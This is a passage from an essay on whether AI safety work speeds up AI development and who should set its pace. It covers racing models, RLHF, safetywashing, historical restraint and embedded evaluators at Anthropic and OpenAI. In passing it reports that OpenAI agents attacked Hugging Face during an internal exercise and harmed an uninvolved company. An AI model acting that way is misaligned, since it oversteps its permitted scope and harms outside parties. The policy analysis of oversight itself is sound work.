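The exception is a company that has already pushed performance so far that going further is too expensive. It can't use extra safety to gain capability, so every safeguard reduces risk. Small improvements may therefore do the most good at reckless companies, which are more likely to be at that limit. At moderately careful companies, only a large improvement is sure to help. A safety discovery could even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires restrictive assumptions. The developer I invented therefore doubles its harm more easily than is realistic.

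Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find conditions under which competitors hold back without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while the safe level of capability rises steadily. Whenever the leading firm exceeds that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, restraint is the only stable outcome, and at intermediate levels either outcome can last.

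Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Restraint is also easier to sustain when exceeding the safe level is more dangerous. Safety research that raises the safe level therefore encourages restraint, while a safeguard that only reduces the danger of exceeding it encourages racing. Firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

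The models give different results on secrecy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once, and knowing more about rivals often raises the danger because a close contest tempts teams to take fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Frontier developers make repeated choices, which favours the second model.

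*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds the effect of money. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. It can also lower the risk, but only when there are few firms, because they then spend part of the money on safety. When there are many firms, they keep racing even if they expect powerful AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. The model offers some support for the race to the top, since rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course (UChicago Harris, 2026).

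*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares requiring safety work with limiting the pace of development. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without either measure, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, reduces that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research reduces it to 4.1% and lengthens the race to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

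Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. The model also assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing with time and that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, so delay is bound to look valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to accept these assumptions in part. Much safety research involves studying existing models, and a race leaves researchers less time to do this at each level of capability.

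### How a safety technique helped to sell chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a real case against which to check these models. After pre-training alone, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with an insult. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

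Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step towards controlling much more capable systems. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and some of the team went on to prepare the technique for commercial products. ChatGPT, which used it, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. A safety technique may therefore have started a race to develop AI.

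Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He thought RLHF had mattered little to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, so investment would have come later but more suddenly. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

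A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat interface and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3.

Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI released a model trained with RLHF, replacing one trained to imitate highly rated answers. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. As evidence on the other side, the critic pointed to Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notoriously aggressive and seemed to have been built without RLHF. The critic considered it commercially unviable. Neither example reliably isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may have changed other things between its two models, and the account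 of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. A reply estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the true effect was larger, because the $10 billion was aimed more directly at powerful AI and because ChatGPT might have made the race much more intense.

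According to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, even a small early gain can have large effects later, because progress is exponential for a time. This is only partly right. If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain today grows in absolute terms each year, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, about five days. An early gain would bring them forward by much more only if it also raised the rate of growth, as it might by setting off a race for investment.

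In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) extends the criticism to most work on alignment. He calls it "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for safety that makes their products acceptable to customers, governments and the media, but not enough to protect society from the dangerous technologies that powerful AI would help people invent. An army or a terrorist could also retrain an aligned model to remove its restrictions. He therefore believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside the companies.

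Christiano compares holding back useful safety work to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. The comparison is fair for people who use today's chatbots, who would have had worse products in exchange for a short delay. It is weaker as a reply to Nielsen, whose main complaint is that market incentives draw too many people into one kind of safety work. RLHF fits the pattern in the simple model, but by making chatbots more pleasant to use, it raised B, the reward for speed, as well as k. Still, the estimated speedup of days or weeks is far less than a doubling of pace.

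### When a safety score measures capability

Companies can also speed up development in the name of safety if their safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety tests do this. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

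| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| It gives the kind of answer people prefer | 78.7% |
| It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| It resists tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
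| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could improve its results on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise that model as safer. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

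Truthfulness and moral knowledge still have value despite the high correlations. The correlations suggest that these qualities will improve as models grow, and that safety researchers should therefore work on other problems. They do not show that a particular safety technique works only by adding capability, since a researcher can test a technique on one model while holding everything else fixed. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones might rank differently.

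The negative correlations matter more for the pace of development. More capable models tended to flatter users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so increasing capability alone made these problems worse. Work on these problems is therefore unlikely to be capability research presented as safety research.

Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, researchers describe ordinary projects as safety work to win grants, and companies want to look responsible. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting progress on a part of a bias benchmark that its designers had included only to check comprehension. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

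### Whether a reputation for safety pays

Looking responsible could speed up development by attracting customers and staff and by persuading governments to regulate lightly. This claim, often called legitimation, differs from risk compensation because it could be true even if the safety work doesn't reduce harm.

The best evidence on whether safety speeds development concerns hiring. Amodei credits recruits drawn to Anthropic by its good practices with spreading those practices to its rivals, and the same recruits help Anthropic build its next model. He adds that safety sometimes also attracts customers and the media. But recruits who say they joined for safety may be giving a flattering reason for accepting a well-paid job. A better test would compare how often candidates accept offers before and after a company adopts or drops a safety practice.

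The effect of regulation is harder to judge. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan reports that it commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Critics could argue that the government accepted safety work in place of restraint, but they would need evidence that the White House would otherwise have imposed something stricter. In Gan's model, the accord's audits may reduce risk, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

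A company's support for regulation does not by itself show that it is trying to win goodwill. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm can benefit from regulation that binds every firm, because it no longer has to cut back on safety to keep up with competitors.

A reputation for caution can also cost a company money. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as a sign that cautious labs may give up profitable contracts. Losing contracts slows the cautious company, but if its investors move to a less careful company, the industry may not slow down.

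### What safeguards cost

The main reason to doubt that safeguards always accelerate development is that they require chips and engineers that could otherwise be used to speed it up, as OpenAI found with its new monitoring. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra resources a safe system requires compared with an equally capable unsafe one.

The tax may delay development less than one would expect. In Gan's calibration, a lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, and partly because Gan assumes that halving the computing power for research slows the research by less than a third.

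The simple model can be used to calculate how large a tax would keep risk compensation from increasing harm. Suppose a safeguard doubles k but reduces what the developer earns from each unit of pace by 20%. The developer still increases its pace from 4 to 6.4, and harm rises from 16 to about 20. Harm falls below its original level only if the safeguard reduces those earnings by more than about 29%.

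Safeguards differ greatly in how likely they are to speed up development. RLHF earned companies more than it cost because customers preferred the result. Customers wouldn't notice if a company isolated a model during training or guarded its weights against theft. Such protections are therefore less likely to speed up development, but a company also has little commercial incentive to adopt them unless its rivals have to bear the same burden.

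## Whether the course of development can be changed, and who should decide

If no company will pay for a safeguard on its own, adopting it requires someone who can set rules for the whole industry. Many people in AI doubt that anyone can. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether to build a system, and the only useful work is reducing its harms.

### Too early to know, too late to act

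The British scholar David Collingridge stated this doubt in general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood smog, whole cities relied on driving.

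AI seems to make the dilemma worse, because it changes faster than most technologies while governments move at their usual speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He points out that four years ago models struggled to write one sensible line of code, and now they do most of the programming at the big AI companies.

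Collingridge still saw some hope of control. He advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse, and to look hard for early signs of error. If an employer tries the hypothetical video hiring tool for a year and the scores turn out to be worthless, it can drop the tool only if it has kept its interviewers.

The dilemma also depends on the assumption that people discover a technology's dangers only by using it widely. That was true of cars, but AI developers can learn about some dangers before release, when stopping is still relatively easy. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal exercise. Slower effects, such as the loss of human leverage that Kulveit and his co-authors fear, fit Collingridge's description much better.

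### Competition between companies and with China

Competition is another reason to think the course is fixed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing industry consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

Whether the race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma matters for policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so even a reliable promise from the rival to slow down gives it no reason to do the same. In an assurance game, each developer would rather slow down if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer.

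| The developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. In the assurance game, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing down is better whenever p is above one half. Inspectors who raised a developer's estimate of p from 40% to 60% would lead it to slow down without fining anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone would not change the developer's choice, and governments would also need a penalty worth more than one point.

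Executives and researchers usually describe an assurance game, since they object only to slowing down alone. Such statements are easy to make. But OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay went ahead without a promise from anyone to do the same, which suggests that a short slowdown hurts a leading company less than the argument from competition implies, though a year-long one might be different.

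The version of the argument about China is harder to answer, because no American law binds a Chinese developer. The AI Now Institute objects that this "arms-race logic" makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. This is a good reply to claims about jobs and growth, but a weaker one to a general who fears that China will be first to build a model that can disable power grids, since a monopoly that hurts the economy might still build such a model quickly.

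The argument also applies only to the pace of developing the most capable general-purpose systems, though people often use it to defend more than that. If the United States banned employers from using AI to score job applicants' faces, for example, China would gain no military advantage and hardly any commercial one.

### Three cases of restraint

Scientists and governments have held back technologies before, and the conditions that helped them differ from case to case.

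In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, in a letter published in *Science*, asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, which required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

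Berg's request was easy to comply with. It covered a few well-defined experiments and lasted about seven months. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Frontier AI also has few developers, and their need for enormous numbers of chips makes them easy to find. But they depend on investors and customers, who want the next model soon, and no public body can stop them by withholding a grant.

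Asilomar is also an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to question the course of development. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The moratorium slowed the research for a few months. The precautions that followed made the research acceptable, and a large industry grew out of it.

Scientists have called for restraint on mirror-image bacteria before anyone can build them. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and every known organism makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would reverse these and all its other handed molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In *Confronting risks of mirror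 life* (2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had previously hoped to build such an organism, asked that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work.

The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make a mirror bacterium, so the fact that nobody has made one is not yet evidence that their request works. The request does show that experts can act on a theoretical danger while changing course is still easy, which the Collingridge dilemma suggests they will rarely do. It helped that they were giving up so little, since chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules for medicines without creating a living mirror cell, and an army would have no use for a microbe it could not control. With frontier AI, however, the benefits and dangers often come from the same system. For example, a model that can design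 a new drug may also be able to help design a pathogen.

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake naked one, shows that legislators can still prohibit a use of AI after it has spread. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and such apps had been around since at least 2019. The victims were easy to identify, few people would publicly defend the apps, and a law that binds every seller in the EU market leaves no careful company at a disadvantage. Most of these conditions hold for other narrow uses of AI, but none holds for frontier AI in general, which has hundreds of millions of satisfied users.

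The ban is only days old, so nobody can say how well it works. Many general image generators could produce the same pictures if their developers removed the filters, so enforcing a limit on scope will still require a good deal of ordinary harm reduction. The law that created the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, until December 2027 or later.

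The cases show that people can change at least part of the course of AI development. The EU has just changed the scope of AI, and people can probably also stop something that few would profit from. The cases are much weaker evidence that anyone could slow frontier AI for years, because none of them required a rich industry to give up its main product.

### Coordination in 2026

In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in AI development when needed, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

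Employees of frontier AI companies followed in July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

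The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They followed Collingridge's advice to keep a choice open before knowing whether they would need it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that if nobody lays the groundwork in advance, coordination will either fail or rely on much worse methods. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he also signed to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This alone helps in an assurance game, because a developer that knows its rivals' leading scientists would consider slowing down has less reason to expect those rivals to race. But employees can't commit their employers to anything, and the statement left the tools undefined.

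Governments have done less than the signatories wanted. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit the pace of AI development, and President Trump has refused to slow it. After a summit with China that month, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

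A channel for reporting incidents could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for an attack, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other's companies are developing AI. Until someone can check that, neither government will have much confidence that the other will cooperate, and an assurance game depends on that confidence.

A dispute over codebreaking in December tested how AI companies respond when a government asks them to pause research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause but described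 steps to reduce harm. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Their answer may still have been right. Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but should not slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If foreign researchers are close behind, a pause leaves defenders less time to replace weak codes. The NSA is also a questionable judge because it breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret for its own use. Moving a decision from a company to the government doesn't ensure that whoever makes it represents the public.

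### What delay costs

Even if people could slow AI development, doing so might be a mistake. Suppose an AI system would help to find a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year. Delaying the system by six months would result in 25,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims, whereas the victim of a false arrest is known. Delay also gives less careful rivals time to catch up.

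Economists have tried to work out how fast a new technology should be adopted. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back in time. As long as no disaster occurs, people become more confident that none will.

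A made-up example shows the effect of this learning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 30% chance that it causes a disaster each year. The chance of three years without a disaster is 0.7³, or about 34%, if the technology is dangerous, and 100% if it is safe. After three such years, the chance that it is dangerous has therefore fallen from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best rate of adoption usually starts low and rises, because it makes sense for a few sectors to switch early and for most to wait until the danger looks smaller.

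They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly, since they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but usually can't achieve the best outcome, because some sectors are more dangerous than others.

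The model gives a strong reason to treat a power grid differently from a video game. It is less useful for deciding how fast to train frontier models. It assumes that damage occurs where people have adopted the technology, but OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had no part in the exercise.

The economist Charles Jones considers extinction directly in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Suppose that while AI development continues, income grows at a rate g each year and there is a yearly chance δ of human extinction. If society stops after T years, people keep their higher incomes and the danger ends. Expected welfare is then

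e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the value of living with income c. The best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

Jones takes v to be about 6 today. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, that takes 40 years, during which income grows about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. If the value of extra income falls off faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1 in the usual formula), society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

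The figures show how much depends on a value judgement, because the technology is identical in both cases and only the weight that people give to becoming very rich has changed. An AI engineer may know more than other people about δ, but has no special knowledge about how much risk of extinction is worth running for a given income. The figures are not forecasts, and a real society could not expect the danger to end on the day it stopped.

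### Karpf's objection to industry setting the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's September essay by asking why the AI industry should regulate itself. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives push companies to lower their standards. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in Karpf's view Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf thinks each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt tests it already uses, and that Anthropic will revise any proposal that gets in its way.

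The record supports the last charge quite well. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause as the higher safety levels approached, OpenAI began rewriting its rules when its models neared the critical thresholds, and Google deleted its list of forbidden applications. The claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair, at least since November, when he proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit AI self-improvement.

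Karpf would rather existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. This depends on governments that are willing to act, and Trump's is reluctant to slow the industry. Some American states are more willing. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the main sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, describes the recent behaviour of AI agents as "a warning shot to us all". But state legislators can't negotiate with China, and much of the law they have passed follows the industry's own practice.

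Embedded evaluators, the part of Amodei's plan that already exists, are the best test of Karpf's argument. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from the company.

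### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and stop

In October 2026 Anthropic provided six people from METR with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk-assessment staff use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

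In September, Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provide some of the details.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
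|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models and selected tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

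Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they often tell an investigator what to look for. Apollo's team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who contact it without prior approval. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

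OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In October it had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly.

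METR's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access can reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a factor above 2 "plausible". METR read both versions, and most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

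METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. METR's findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR, and nobody outside the company could have made that case as well without those findings.

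Redaction limits this kind of influence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Critics of the race should take this reason seriously, since a public guide to faster AI research would make the race worse. But the public needs the same evidence to judge whether the race has become too fast. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment. Its right to redact the six-person team's work is narrower, so the first reports under the new terms may contain more.

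Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators. If Anthropic pays them, they have a reason to please it, but if it doesn't, they will earn far less than the engineers they work beside, whose entry-level salaries he puts at around $400,000, and many of them will eventually apply to join the company. METR chose the second risk. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which could slow evaluators' moves into jobs at the company.

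METR's ties to AI companies aren't only financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that accountants must meet. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which give METR the right to publish without a veto but not the power to stop a training run. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement too.

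Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But the old promise to pause had the same protection, and Anthropic dropped it anyway. Karpf is therefore right that embedded evaluators are no substitute for a regulator. His comparison with Arthur Andersen is too harsh on METR, which takes no fee and has already contradicted Anthropic. The evaluators are also asked only to check whether a company manages its risks as it says it does, not whether it should build its next model.

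### A review that asked what a project was for

British researchers and funders once tried a review with a wider remit. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten define responsible innovation as a "collective stewardship of science and innovation". They want researchers to anticipate where their work might lead, examine their own assumptions, involve other people early, and change course in response to what they learn. An ordinary risk review mostly covers a product's effects, but Stilgoe and his colleagues would also ask why anyone wants the product, who will benefit and what the alternatives are.

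Their main example is SPICE, a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some scientists think reflective particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. The SPICE team planned to test a possible way of delivering them by spraying water from a hose held one kilometre up by a balloon, at a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water would have harmed nobody, so a review that considered only safety would have approved the test quickly.

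The research council that funded SPICE instead held back approval for the test until the project passed a stage gate, a review at a fixed point that decides whether work may go on. An independent panel, which Macnaghten chaired, met in June 2011 and applied five criteria:

1. The team had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
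3. The team had explained the purpose of the project clearly to the public.
4. The team had described possible future uses and effects, and planned to keep reviewing them.
5. The team had found ways to understand the views of the public and other interested groups.

The panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the rest. The council postponed the test, and environmental groups campaigned against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He was concerned about a patent application involving people connected with the project, which covered similar technology, and about the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering research. The laboratory and computer work continued.

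The stage gate delayed the test and made purpose and ownership legitimate subjects for discussion, and concerns of that kind later led to the cancellation. It also separated the question of doing the research from the question of using the technology, which a vote on the test would have confused. In discussion groups that Nick Pidgeon and colleagues held about SPICE, almost all the participants were willing to consider the test as research, but very few were comfortable with spraying particles to cool the planet.

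Someone worried about climate change could object that the review helped to block harmless research that might have been useful. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten were involved in the process they describe, so they are not neutral judges of it.

In AI, a stage gate would come before a large training run. The developer would have to explain what the model is for, what else could meet the same need and how it had found out what the public thinks. The video hiring tool might well fail, because its developer would struggle to explain why a work-sample test wouldn't be enough. The research council could insist on a review because it controlled the funding, but frontier developers raise their money privately, so a government would need another way to require one, such as a licence to train very large models.

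### What polls and local votes can decide

An AP-NORC poll of October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, while 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but AP-NORC has no such interest and its result is consistent with the institute's.

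Polls are a poor way to decide how fast AI should develop. Respondents give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too fast, and their answer might change if the question mentioned a delayed cancer drug. People who dislike the pace may care more about rents or wages when they vote. Polls of Americans also leave out most of the people whom American AI will affect. But the polls do weaken a common defence of the present course, that companies are simply giving the public what it wants.

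Votes on data centres, unlike polls, have legal force. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These are good subjects for a local vote because they affect a data centre's neighbours, while most of its customers live elsewhere.

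Local votes on data centres are hard to interpret as a verdict on AI. People may vote against a data centre because of the noise even if they use a chatbot every day, or for it because of the tax revenue even if they fear superintelligence. Voters also can't choose which kinds of AI to allow, because the same chips can be used to search for a vaccine or to score job applicants' faces. If three towns refuse a data centre, the company will probably build in a fourth. If hundreds refuse, land and electricity for data centres will cost more everywhere, which may slow the development of useful and harmful systems alike.

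A local decision can be more selective than this. In 1976, after Asilomar, Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work for several months and appointed a panel of residents, who listened to scientists on both sides. Early in 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with stricter precautions than the national guidelines required, and the council wrote its recommendations into law. The residents had time and information, and they could choose which experiments to allow and on what terms. They also had a clear claim to decide, since an escaped microbe would have reached them first. A comparable panel for a frontier model would need members from everywhere people will use the model, and only national legislatures, probably several acting together, could give the panel the power to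 refuse.
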